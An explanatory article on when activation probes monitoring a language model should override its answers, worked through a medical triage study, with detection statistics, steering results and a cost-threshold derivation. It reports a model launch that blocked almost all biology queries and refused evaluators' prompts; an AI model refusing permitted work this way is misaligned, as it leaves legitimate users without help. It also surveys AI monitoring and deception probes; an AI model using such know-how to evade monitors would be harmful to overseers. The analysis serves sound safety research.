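# When an internal-state monitor should override a language model's output

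## Probes, outputs and what it means to override

An internal-state monitor is a program that uses the numbers a language model computes while processing text to estimate whether something is wrong. It is usually a probe, a small classifier that takes some of those numbers and returns a score for one property, such as whether a patient's message describes an emergency or whether a request is part of a cyberattack. Most safety checks on language models examine only the user's request or the model's answer. A probe uses the computation in between, so it can signal a hazard when the answer gives no sign of one. Overriding the output means using that signal to replace, delay or withhold what would have followed from the answer alone. Whether this is wise depends on the quality of the signal and the consequences of mistakes.

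*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested a medical assistant instructed to do triage for Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. A care coordinator passes on a patient's message, and the model has to assess whether it contains a clinical hazard. If it does, the model should recommend an action, such as calling 911 or contacting a doctor; if not, it should offer reassurance. Suppose a patient writes that her lips have begun to swell since she started a new antibiotic, and the model answers that mild reactions are common and she can mention it at her next appointment. A probe on the same model returns a high hazard score, but by default the coordinator sees only the answer.

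### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new list of numbers for the token, which the next layer takes as input. These lists are called activations, or hidden states. They hold rich information about the computation, but a human reader cannot interpret the raw numbers (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the open model from Alibaba that Basu and colleagues probed, has 28 layers, each producing 3,584 numbers per token, so a 100-token message produces about ten million numbers.

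If messages about emergencies tend to raise some activations and lower others, a probe can detect the difference from a weighted sum of all the activations, even if no single one stands for "emergency". *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the baseline method, which is to train a logistic regression classifier on one layer's activations using a labelled dataset. For the triage assistant, physicians label each message as hazardous or harmless, the language model processes the messages, and a fitting procedure finds the probe weights that best separate the two groups, without changing the language model.

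The finished linear probe has one weight for each activation and one extra number, the bias:

score = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b the bias. The product w · h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. The bias is added to this sum, and the sigmoid function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. For example, if a model had only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe had weights 0.8, 0.3 and −1.2, the products would be 1.6, −0.3 and −0.6, which add up to 0.7. A bias of −0.4 would bring this down to 0.3, which the sigmoid would turn into a score of 0.57. This score can be read as a probability only if about 57% of the messages that receive it turn out to be hazards. A probe whose scores match the actual frequencies in this way is called calibrated, and training does not guarantee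 calibration on new cases.

Each token in a message has its own list of activations, but this probe takes a single list, so the designer has to combine them. Basu and colleagues averaged the activations over all the input tokens. Averaging does badly when a long text contains one short dangerous passage, because the rest of the text weakens the signal. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, therefore also tried scoring every token separately, smoothing the scores with a running average and keeping the highest value. Some probes are small neural networks rather than linear. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, built one with six layers and 12.6 million parameters, only 0.16% of the size of the model it monitors.

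All these designs are attractive because they require little extra computation. The model already has to compute its activations to produce an answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, an account of the filters on its Claude models, describes activations as intermediate computations that are normally "used, then discarded". A linear probe on Qwen adds 3,584 multiplications to score a list of activations, while the model performs roughly seven billion for every token. A second language model acting as monitor has to process the whole conversation again. Cunningham and colleagues put the extra computation at about 25% when a smaller Claude model monitors a larger one. For a probe, they used an illustrative figure of 0.1% because the true value is confidential. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found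 that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models with around a millionth of the computation. Khatri and colleagues' much larger probe took under a millisecond, compared with 50 to 500 milliseconds for generating a response.

These figures exclude the cost of labels and of responding to alarms. Having a nurse review a flagged message costs far more than the computation that flagged it. The figures also assume access to the model's internals, which customers using a commercial interface usually lack. Even so, such probes are already in production use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports their deployment in Google's Gemini, Anthropic screens traffic to Claude with one, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring.

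### What an alarm can get right and wrong

A score triggers an alarm when it passes a cut-off called the score threshold. Each case has one of four outcomes. The counts below, for 1,000 patient messages, are invented.

| | Hazard | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 32 true positives | 96 false positives | 128 |
| No alarm | 8 false negatives | 864 true negatives | 872 |
| All | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

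The base rate is the share of messages that are hazards, here 40 of 1,000, or 4%. The true positive rate, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of hazards that raise an alarm, here 32 of 40, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that raise an alarm, here 96 of 960, or 10%. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, here 32 of 128, or 25%.

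Three in four alarms are false, even though the probe errs on only one harmless message in ten, because harmless messages outnumber hazards by 24 to 1. If 400 of 1,000 messages were hazards, the same error rates would produce 320 correct alarms and 60 false ones, a positive predictive value of 84%. Researchers often balance their test sets in published work. McKenzie and colleagues, for instance, made theirs half high-stakes and half low-stakes. The true and false positive rates from such a set can carry over to a clinic if the cases are alike, but the share of correct alarms cannot unless half the clinic's messages are also emergencies.

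Lowering the score threshold raises both rates. The probe in the table might then catch 38 of the 40 hazards, with 288 false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hazard scores above a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The table's messages form 38,400 pairs of one hazard and one harmless message, and an AUROC of 0.92 would mean the hazard scores higher in about 35,300 of them.

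AUROC is convenient for comparing probes across all thresholds, but a monitor runs at one threshold at a time. Cunningham and colleagues warn that ordinary AUROC is an unreliable guide at the low false positive rates a production system needs, and they measured the area only between rates of 0.1% and 10%. McKenzie and colleagues' preferred probe averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on the development datasets, but in testing the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false positive rate of 1%. At those rates, a monitor would find 17 of the 40 hazards in the thousand messages above and raise about 10 false alarms.

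### Detecting, deciding and acting

Catching a hazard with a monitor involves a detection, a decision and an action. Kramár and colleagues separate these steps in their notation. The probe produces a score, the system compares it with a threshold to get a yes or no, and after a yes the system can run a mitigation instead of continuing to generate text. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, likewise describes monitoring as preventing harm by detecting concerning behaviour and then triggering automated safeguards or human review. A probe may rank messages almost perfectly and still miss most emergencies if the threshold is too high. Even with a well-placed threshold, an alarm is no help if the nurse who receives it doesn't read it until the next morning.

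How many false alarms are tolerable also depends on the action an alarm triggers. McKenzie and colleagues judged that a monitor with their probe's detection rate could not be used alone where false alarms directly affect users. Where an alarm only triggers further analysis, they considered the probe promising as a first filter, at false positive rates of 20% to 40%. Anthropic's system likewise escalates a flagged exchange to a stronger classifier instead of refusing it outright.

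For the triage assistant, an alarm might replace the reassuring answer with advice to call 911, or it might hold the answer until a nurse has read the message. With the counts in the table, up to 96 people would go to hospital unnecessarily under the first policy, while a nurse would read 96 extra messages under the second. The probe makes the same errors in both cases, so the threshold probability, the chance of a hazard at which acting and not acting have equal expected loss, depends on the action, not the probe.

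### Two directions of override

The model's answer is a kind of classification too, since it either urges action or does not, but it is free text that someone has to read as a yes or a no. Basu and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "call 911" and "same day", and counted any answer without one as a failure to detect a hazard. The measured rate of missed hazards therefore depends partly on how the answers are read.

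The property the probe scores also matters. McKenzie and colleagues' probe looks for high-stakes interactions, those in which a model's output could have serious consequences, and a good answer to a high-stakes question needs no override. The triage probe looks for a hazard in the patient's message. If it correctly detects one and the model's answer is reassuring, the answer is wrong. Because this probe works on the input, its score can be ready before the model starts answering.

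An override can either raise an alarm on an answer that treats the case as safe or cancel a warning in the answer. Suppose the model's answers urge action on 20 of the 40 hazards in the table and on 48 of the 960 harmless messages. Suppose also that the probe raises alarms on 15 of the 20 hazards that the answers miss, and on 80 harmless messages that the answers correctly treat as safe. Acting on these 95 alarms raises the number of hazards caught from 20 to 35 and the number of false alarms from 48 to 128. It cannot lose a hazard that the answers had already caught. Only 16% of these 95 alarms are correct, and this is the figure needed to decide whether to override. The share for all the probe's alarms is higher, at 25%, because it includes hazards that the answers also catch.

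The trade-off is different when the probe cancels warnings. On the same counts, the model issues 68 warnings, and the probe raises no alarm on 35 of them. Dropping those 35 would spare 32 people a false alarm but leave 3 patients in danger without the advice the model had given them. Cancelling warnings also relies on a stronger claim, that a low score is evidence of safety, but the score may be low only because the probe's training data contained no hazard of that sort. The main case here is raising an alarm on a reassuring answer, because such monitors are meant to catch missed hazards and because mistaken alarms are usually easier to undo.

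### The argument for overriding

One might ask why anybody should override a faulty output when they could repair the model. Basu and colleagues did try to correct the answers by intervening in the model's internal computation, with limited success, and suggested that a probe could instead serve as an independent monitor that flags cases for human review. The argument for using one in that way has five premises:

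1. The activations carry information about the hazard.
2. The output fails to use that information.
3. The probability inferred from the probe's score holds in deployment.
4. The action helps when the alarm is right.
5. The gain from correct alarms exceeds the cost of false ones.

The argument needs all five. If the answers already reflected everything the probe can read, its correct alarms would mostly repeat warnings the patient would get anyway. A score that meant a nine-in-ten chance of an emergency among the test messages might mean one in five among the messages that reach a clinic, where emergencies are rarer and people describe them differently. The alarm about the swollen lips may be correct but not help the patient if she has already gone to hospital on her own by the time the nurse calls back. And a policy that helps every patient it correctly flags can still do harm overall if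 false alarms take up time nurses would have spent on other urgent cases.

A high AUROC is evidence for the first premise and little else. Testing the second requires comparing the monitor's results with the model's answers on the same cases, and testing the third requires labelled cases from the place where the monitor will run. The last two premises partly raise questions about the clinic: how fast a nurse responds, what she can do for the patient, and what other work she puts aside to do it. With a better probe, she would have fewer false alarms to read, but those questions would still need answers.

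## What a disagreement between probe and output shows

When a probe gives the message about the swollen lips a high score and the model answers that mild reactions are common, the disagreement has several possible explanations. The activations may carry information about the emergency that the output fails to use, which would confirm both of the first two premises. The probe may be wrong, or the person or program scoring the answer may have misread it. The model may also have come close to recommending urgent care. In that case its output probabilities already contain the warning, which can be found without a probe.

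### The triage experiment

Basu and colleagues tested both premises on 400 patient messages. A physician wrote half of them to cover 18 kinds of hazard, from anaphylaxis to drug interactions. The other half were real messages from Medicaid patients, with identifying details removed. Three physicians judged each message independently and settled disagreements by consensus, classifying 144 messages as hazardous and 256 as harmless.

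Qwen's answers urged action on 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%) and on 40 of the harmless messages. The researchers trained a probe at each of the model's 28 layers to predict the physicians' labels, and tested each probe only on messages excluded from its training. The best probe, at layer 23, reached an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers compared this AUROC, written as 98.2%, with the 45.1% of hazards on which Qwen urged action, and described the difference as a 53-percentage-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

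If the information is in the model, an obvious remedy is to make the model use it in its answer. Basu and colleagues tried four methods of steering, which means altering a model's activations while it generates text. One method used Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs model that passes its computation through 33,732 named concepts, which a user can turn up or down. The other three used Qwen.

| Change to the computation | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections spoiled |
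|---|---|---|---|
| Turn hazard concepts down | Steerling | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Turn random concepts down | Steerling | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Raise 20 hazard features | Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Add a direction at layer 22 | Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Add a direction at layer 23 | Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

In Steerling, changing the hazard concepts did no better than changing concepts at random. For Qwen, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a larger set of features. Of these features, 3,695 were associated with hazards, but raising the top 20 neither corrected any wrong outputs nor made any correct ones wrong.

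The last two methods add a direction to the activations, computed as the average activation over hazards the model caught minus the average over hazards it missed. At low strength, each method corrected as many cases as it spoiled. At high strength (see the table), the better method corrected 19 of the 79 misses and turned 4 of the 65 correct detections into misses, a net gain of 15. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at that strength, but at half the strength a random direction spoiled more cases than it corrected. They also tested the direction on the same 144 hazards they used to compute it, and did not report its effect on the harmless messages. Adding a direction strongly enough to make more answers urgent may well have raised false alarms too.

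In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) added probe-derived directions to seven models at six strengths each, and not one wrong answer to a trivia question became right. A probe could still work as a monitor, because it can detect a pattern that accompanies hazards even if the model's later layers do not use that pattern. But these failures weaken the idea that the model has recognised the hazard and needs only a small intervention to report it.

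### What the 53-point gap measures

AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all score thresholds, while sensitivity measures it at only one. Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 would catch only 45% of hazards if someone set its threshold high enough, so the difference between the two figures has no clear meaning.

The published counts allow comparisons on a common scale. Qwen's yes-or-no answers have an AUROC of 0.65 if ties count as half. The answers were right on 281 of the 400 messages (70%), and the layer-23 probe was right on 385 (96%). The gap is 33 points in AUROC and 26 points in accuracy, which is smaller than 53 points but still large.

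Some of the remaining disagreement comes from how Basu and colleagues scored the answers. Their keyword list included "call your doctor", but Qwen was addressing a care coordinator and often wrote something like "contact the patient's healthcare provider". When they refined the list, without changing the probe, sensitivity rose from 0.451 to 0.729, and the number of missed hazards, which the probe might have helped to fix, fell from 79 to 39.

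Even the refined figure depends on what counts as a correct answer. Of the 144 hazards, 21 concerned privacy, where the right advice may be to withhold information and need not mention a doctor. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) found a similar problem in scoring six frontier models. On the four cases behind a widely reported triage failure rate, the models appeared to under-react 17% of the time with the original answer format and 50% in free text. All the free-text answers counted as misses recommended care the same day.

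The choice of messages also helped the probe. Hazards made up 132 of the 200 physician-written messages (66%) but only 12 of the 200 real ones (6%). A classifier could therefore do well by recognising who wrote a message. The following calculation is not in the paper, but uses its counts. Suppose a score is 1 for every physician-written message and 0 for every real one, and contains no medical information at all. There are 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs of one hazard and one harmless message. The hazard scores higher in the 132 × 188 pairs where it is physician-written and the harmless message is real. The two tie when both come from the same source:

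AUROC = [132 × 188 + ½ (132 × 68 + 12 × 188)] / 36,864 = 30,432 / 36,864 ≈ 0.83

Telling physician-written messages from real ones would be enough to reach an AUROC of 0.83, but not 0.982, which leaves only about 680 pairs in the wrong order. Even if all 680 were among the 8,976 pairs of physician-written messages, the AUROC for those messages would be about 0.92. The probe must therefore have separated hazards from harmless messages within the physician-written set. The guarantee is much weaker for the real messages, which are the kind a deployed monitor would score. They form only 2,256 pairs, so if all 680 errors were among them, their AUROC would be 0.70.

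The results by layer raise a further doubt, because the probe already reached 0.9635 at layer 0, where the model has done hardly any processing. The other layers improved on that by less than 0.02. Layer 0 activations averaged over a whole message are close to a summary of which words it contains, so an ordinary text classifier trained on the same labels might have done nearly as well. The researchers did not test one.

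The first premise still holds, at least for the physician-written messages. The second holds in a weaker form, because Qwen missed 39 hazards even under the more generous reading of its answers.

### An answer cut off at the wrong point

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, offer a rival explanation of such gaps, which is that the information is present in the output but the wrong cut-off is applied to it. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Exactly half did, and the model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even for logical structures absent from the probe's training data.

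Before it produces a token, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit makes a token more likely. If the only permitted answers are YES and NO and the model picks the likelier, the answer depends on one number:

margin = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

The model answers YES when the margin is above zero. Suppose that valid conclusions have margins of about 4 and invalid ones about 2. The model would then say YES to everything, although a cut-off of 3 would separate the two groups. The experiment produced a similar result. The margin ranked conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, but all 1,200 margins were positive. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single new cut-off, always testing it on logical structures not used in the fitting, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, because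 it centred the margins on zero.

The same pattern appeared across 90 combinations of five models and differently worded prompts. Accuracy fell steadily as the margins moved away from the cut-off (rank correlation −0.93), but how well the margin ranked conclusions changed much less.

If this also happens in triage, the second premise is true of the answer's text but false of the probabilities behind it. An override could still be right, but the margin could trigger it. A customer without access to activations could compute the margin wherever the interface provides token probabilities.

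A wrong cut-off explains only part of the gap. The probe beat the margin by 0.076 of AUROC in the small model and by 0.008 in an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. Such a difference can mean little for individual cases, as the results for the 4-billion-parameter model show. That model answered 82 of the 1,200 questions wrongly, and the probe was right on 52 of those. The probe had an AUROC of 0.989 and was right 95.0% of the time overall, which implies that it was wrong on 30 questions the model had answered correctly. The two therefore disagreed on 82 questions (52 plus 30), and the probe was right on 63% of them. Most of the probe's successes were on questions the model had also answered correctly.

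Basu and colleagues did not measure a comparable margin, but they tracked how highly the model ranked words such as "911" and "emergency" as the next token after the prompt. Even for the hazards it caught, the average rank of these words at the last layer was 13,380th out of about 152,000. This is weak evidence against a cut-off problem, because an answer that recommends calling 911 rarely begins with "911". A better test would be to ask Qwen for a YES or NO on each message and compare the margin with the probe.

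### Where a new cut-off would not help

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, found an output that changing the cut-off could not fix. They studied guard models, which read the record of an AI agent's messages and tool calls and label it safe or unsafe. They used 180 pairs of records that differed only in the description of the tool the agent calls. In one pair, the agent sends a user's login details to a tool. In the safe version, the tool's two inputs are called "username" and "password", and the description explains each. In the unsafe version, they are called "u" and "p" with no explanation, so the description doesn't show which one should receive the password.

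The researchers measured how often the unsafe record in each pair got the higher score. When the score was the difference between a guard's logits for "unsafe" and "safe", a margin like the one above, all three guards did no better than chance. When the score came from a direction in the activations, the figure reached 94% in the guards and 98% in general-purpose models. That figure fell to near chance (54%) when the researchers made the same edit to a tool the agent never called, so the activation score was not merely detecting a missing explanation.

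This is good evidence that activations can hold a distinction that does not show up even in how the output ranks cases. However, the comparison was uneven, because Jiao and Anderson estimated their direction from labelled examples of this defect, while the guards had only their developers' training. The benchmark's designers consider the labelled defect hazardous, but nobody reran the tools to see whether anything went wrong.

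A broader test compared systems on six collections of agent records, using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that counts both missed cases and false alarms. A linear probe scored 80.7 and the best guard 62.3. Choosing a new threshold for each collection raised the guard only to 65.5, so a poorly chosen threshold explains little of the gap. But when the researchers retrained all the weights of the probe's underlying model on the probe's training data, that model's own output scored 84.2, better than the linear probe, though more elaborate probes reached 86.2. Much of the probe's lead over the guards therefore came from training on relevant labels. Basu and colleagues' probe had the same advantage over Qwen, because it learned what the physicians counted as a hazard from hundreds of examples, while Qwen had a short instruction.

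A probe can also detect a mistake without predicting whether it will make the final answer wrong. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and planted a mistake in an earlier step. In all five model variants they tested, a probe could distinguish problems with a planted mistake from clean ones, with an AUROC above 0.98. The best uncertainty measure based on output probabilities reached 0.694, so the activations held information that the model's confidence did not show. But the probe was no better than guessing at predicting which planted mistakes would spoil a final answer that the model otherwise got right, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53.

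The triage probe is closer to its target, because the physicians labelled the hazard itself. But its score is the same whether the model then gives good or bad advice, so the score is evidence of a mistake only when considered together with the answer.

Internal signals are not always strong. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) studied models that answer from retrieved documents, and its best linear probe on Qwen 2.5 7B predicted danger with an accuracy of only 0.645. The paper concludes that information about the danger exists inside the model but does not reach the step that selects an action. With a probe this weak, it is hard to tell whether the model fails to use the information or mostly lacks it.

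### Comparison with cheaper signals

A probe has to improve on signals that a clinic could get more easily, such as the model's confidence in the words it generates. Roy and colleagues tested both at detecting wrong answers to 500 trivia questions. Confidence did better in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUROC was 0.752 for confidence and 0.671 for the probe. But confidence is available only once the model has started to answer, while the probe reached 0.630 before the first token. A wrong trivia answer is also a different kind of failure from a missed emergency, since the model may never have learned the fact.

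Another option is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested this on Ouro-RLTT, a "looped" model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin's probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles, before the model had stated an answer, and predicted whether the answer would be right. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, against 0.515 for confidence.

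Part of this success may have come from recognising hard questions. On a second set of 1,164 puzzles, confidence combined with simple facts about the question, such as proof length, reached 0.681, and the probe reached 0.683. Difficulty doesn't explain all of the success, because when Kirin compared a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of pairs. But a small language model trained to read the same 48 tokens as text did so in 72%.

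Kirin then let the model finish four answers to each puzzle and built a baseline that decided which answers to accept, using their agreement, length and confidence along with the facts about the question. Adding the probe to this baseline made no measurable difference. The summary measure of errors among accepted answers changed by 0.0004, with a 95% interval that included zero. The test does not isolate agreement from the rest of the baseline, but the probe did carry some information that agreement did not. When all the other answers agreed, the probe could still tell right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.69. Only 36 of those 1,855 answers were wrong, however, so there was little room for improvement. The probe is faster, since its score is ready after 48 tokens, while the baseline needs four complete answers.

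This matters for the triage result because Basu and colleagues took only one answer per message, at a setting that lets the wording vary between attempts. A second or third attempt might have produced a warning for some of the hazards Qwen missed. A clinic could flag those hazards by checking whether repeated answers disagree.

A second model that reads the text is an even stronger alternative to a probe. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that its best probes for deception performed about as well as GPT-4o reading the transcript, although the researchers had spent more effort refining the probes. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, on a competition to detect lying by AI models, reports that monitors reading only text did much better than expected and could use the context of a conversation in ways that probes could not. The probes worked fairly well in single scenarios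 but could respond to irrelevant signals outside their training data. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes the results of direct comparisons so far as mixed. Probes matched or beat text monitors at tasks such as predicting from a model's written reasoning whether its response would be safe, but internal methods did not help an AI agent that audits other models.

A warning missing from a model's final answer sometimes appears in its written reasoning. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested frontier models on cancer treatment decisions. In 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision left it out. A monitor could look for such cases by comparing the reasoning with the decision, without access to activations.

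### Why a probe can help without adding information

There is a theoretical limit on what a probe can contribute. A model computes its activations from the text in front of it by a fixed procedure. If x is the text and h the activations, then h = f(x), where f stands for the model's layers and weights. For an observer who has the text and can work out everything that follows from it, the activations change nothing:

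P(hazard | x, h) = P(hazard | x)

The same point follows from a general result called the data-processing inequality. Processing x can lose information about the hazard but cannot create any. This limit still applies when the model samples tokens at random, because those tokens become part of the text.

No real observer can work out everything that follows from a text. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but most people still learn something from being told them. Similarly, a message about swollen lips and a new antibiotic may contain all the evidence a specialist needs, while a care coordinator without medical training sees only a mild complaint. Villuri and colleagues therefore define what a model "knows" in terms of usable information, meaning what an observer with limited computation can extract. Processing can increase usable information but not the total. For example,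 the model's layers may rearrange the evidence in the message so that a weighted sum can pick it out.

The size of a probe's advantage depends on what it is compared with. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to intervene or abstain, compared probes with a simple classifier that weighs the words in the prompt. The probes were only slightly better before the model had reasoned about the case. They were much better afterwards, but the classifier had still seen only the prompt. A monitor that also read the reasoning might have closed some of the gap. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which predicts later events in a story, states that its text comparison tests whether probes beat particular text-based predictors, not whether the text lacks the information.

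The limit applies only if the observer has the same text as the model. The activations could provide new information to a coordinator who sees the answer but not the patient's original message, or to a monitor without access to hidden reasoning. Giving them the missing text would be another way to provide that information.

### The probability that decides an override

An override of this kind concerns only the cases in which the answer is reassuring. If s is the probe's score and t is the threshold probability, the rule is to act when

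P(hazard | score = s, output = "safe") > t

The reassuring answer changes the calculation in two ways, which a version of Bayes' theorem shows separately:

odds of a hazard given s and "safe" = odds of a hazard given "safe" × L(s)

L(s) is how many times more common the score s is among hazards the output missed than among harmless messages it correctly called safe.

The first factor depends on the population. In Basu and colleagues' full dataset, under their original reading of the answers, 79 of Qwen's 295 reassuring answers (27%) missed a hazard. Among the real messages, 9 of 179 did (5%). If a score is 20 times as common among missed hazards as among correct reassurances in both populations, it implies an 88% chance of a hazard in the full dataset but only 51% among the real messages. Since 6% of all the real messages involved hazards, Qwen's reassurance barely lowered the probability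 of one.

The second factor, L(s), must be estimated from the hazards that the output missed, which may also be harder for the probe to detect. Basu and colleagues found that the direction separating caught from missed hazards partly lines up with the direction separating hazards from harmless messages, so missed hazards lie closer to harmless messages on average. Estimating L(s) from all hazards would probably give too high a value.

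The rule also applies to the probability of a hazard at each score, not to the average over all alarms. If 40% of the alarms above a score threshold are correct, a message that barely crosses the threshold may still have only a 10% chance of being a hazard. If the clinic has another signal, such as agreement among repeated answers, the probability should be conditional on that signal too. The probe is then useful only if its score can still move the probability across t.

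Basu and colleagues did not report how many alarms the probe raised on reassuring answers, but limits can be calculated from their figures. The layer-23 probe made 15 errors on the 400 messages at its default cut-off. It must therefore have flagged at least 64 of the 79 hazards that Qwen's answers missed, and at least 84% of its alarms on reassuring answers must have been correct. Qwen's reassuring answers missed only nine hazards in the real messages, and the probe's 15 errors could include all nine or none, so the figures guarantee no such minimums there.

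## From the costs of error to a threshold

A high probe score on a reassuring answer might mean a 51% or a 5% chance of an emergency. Whether that justifies an override depends on the threshold probability t, which is determined by how bad it is to act on a harmless message compared with letting a wrong answer stand.

### Deriving the threshold

Take the patient with swollen lips, whom the model has reassured, and suppose the clinic can either let the answer stand or tell her to go to hospital. Let p be the probability that her message is a hazard, given the probe's score and the reassuring answer. Two quantities describe the stakes:

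- B is the cost of a needless intervention, or how much worse it is to act on a harmless message than to leave it alone.
- L is the extra loss from a missed hazard, or how much worse it is to miss one than to catch it.

If the clinic acts, it pays B for nothing with probability 1 − p. If it does not act, it loses L with probability p. Acting has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p) × B < p × L

Multiplying out the left side and collecting the terms in p gives B < p × (B + L), so the clinic should act when

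p > B / (B + L) = t

Doubling both costs leaves t unchanged, so the clinic needs only their ratio.

| Ratio of B to L | Threshold t | False alarms that one caught hazard is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 to 19 | 5% | 19 |
| 1 to 999 | 0.1% | 999 |

The last column restates the ratio in terms of alarms. If the clinic acts on 20 messages that each have a 5% chance of being a hazard, it can expect to catch one hazard and raise 19 false alarms. At a ratio of 1 to 19, the benefit of catching that hazard equals the combined harm of the false alarms. The clinic should accept no worse a trade-off than this for any message, and its average across all alarms should be better. The formula also assumes that acting catches the hazard. An action that only sometimes works has a smaller L and therefore a higher threshold.

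The rule comes from medicine, where doctors often have to treat patients before they are sure of the diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the physicians Pauker and Kassirer's derivation, which starts from the values of four outcomes: treating or not treating a patient who does or does not have the disease. Their threshold is 1/(1 + benefit/harm), where the benefit is what a sick patient gains from treatment and the harm is what a healthy patient loses from it. This equals B/(B + L), with B as the harm and L as the benefit. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) added the option of ordering a test first, which splits the single threshold in two. A monitor has a similar third option, which is to send the case to a reviewer.

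Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the formula for machine learning from a table with one cost for each combination of prediction and truth. These costs can be measured in money, wasted time or the severity of an illness. Elkan points out that standard learning methods aim for accuracy and so implicitly use a threshold of 50%, which is right only if the two kinds of error are equally bad.

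Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. In one published table for German loan applicants, lending to someone who defaults costs 5, the money lost, and refusing someone who would have repaid costs 1, the profit forgone. Consider a bank with four customers, one for each combination of lending or refusing and whether the customer would repay. Under this table, it does 6 worse than a bank with four customers who all borrow and repay, but the real difference in their assets is 8. This mistake doesn't change the threshold, which is 1 in 6 either way, because the threshold depends only on the difference the decision makes for each kind of applicant. A clinic that counted the whole harm of an allergic reaction as L would get the wrong threshold, since a patient who reaches hospital in time still suffers some of that harm.

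### Who bears the costs

B and L are totals, and different people pay different parts of them.

| Error | Cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A legitimate request refused or answered less well | The user |
| | Delay while a case waits for review | The user |
| | Reviewers' time | The operator, and others waiting for the same reviewer |
| | Users who leave | The operator |
| | Reviewers who start to ignore alarms | People in later, real emergencies |
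| Miss | Injury, or treatment that comes too late | The patient |
| | An attack that the model helped with | Third parties |
| | Legal liability and lost trust | The operator |

Some of these costs depend on the number of alarms. One false alarm a day takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, but if there are a hundred, she may start to skim them all, so B for each alarm grows with the total.

The launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how unevenly the burden of errors can fall. Anthropic released the model with almost all biology queries blocked and sent them to a less capable model instead. The company expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. As a result, legitimate biologists got the less capable model for most of their queries. Independent evaluators were affected too. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, they could not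 fully test the model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Claude Opus 4.8. After criticism of separate safeguards on frontier language model development, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It promised to make those safeguards visible and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

The patient and the clinic may therefore want different thresholds. Suppose, with invented figures, that a false alarm makes the patient lose 2 units in worry and time and the clinic lose 3 in staff time. If an emergency is missed, the patient loses 95 and the clinic 5. The patient's threshold is 2/97, or about 2%. The clinic's is 3/8, or about 38%, if it counts only its own losses. Adding up the losses to both gives 5/105, or about 5%. A clinic that set the threshold from its own losses alone would ignore many alarms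 that the patient would want it to act on.

In triage, the patient who might make a needless trip to hospital is also the person a correct alarm would protect. With misuse, a false alarm harms the biologist who is wrongly refused help, while a correct one protects strangers. Asking users how many false alarms they would tolerate therefore leaves out the people with the most to lose from missed misuse.

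### Asking, or reading the ratio off practice

Few people can say offhand how many times worse one error is than another. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, suggest an easier question for a urologist: how many men would you biopsy to find one high-grade prostate cancer? A urologist who answers 10 accepts nine needless biopsies for each cancer found, so the threshold is 10%. A nurse could similarly say how many reassured patients she would call back to find one emergency the model had missed.

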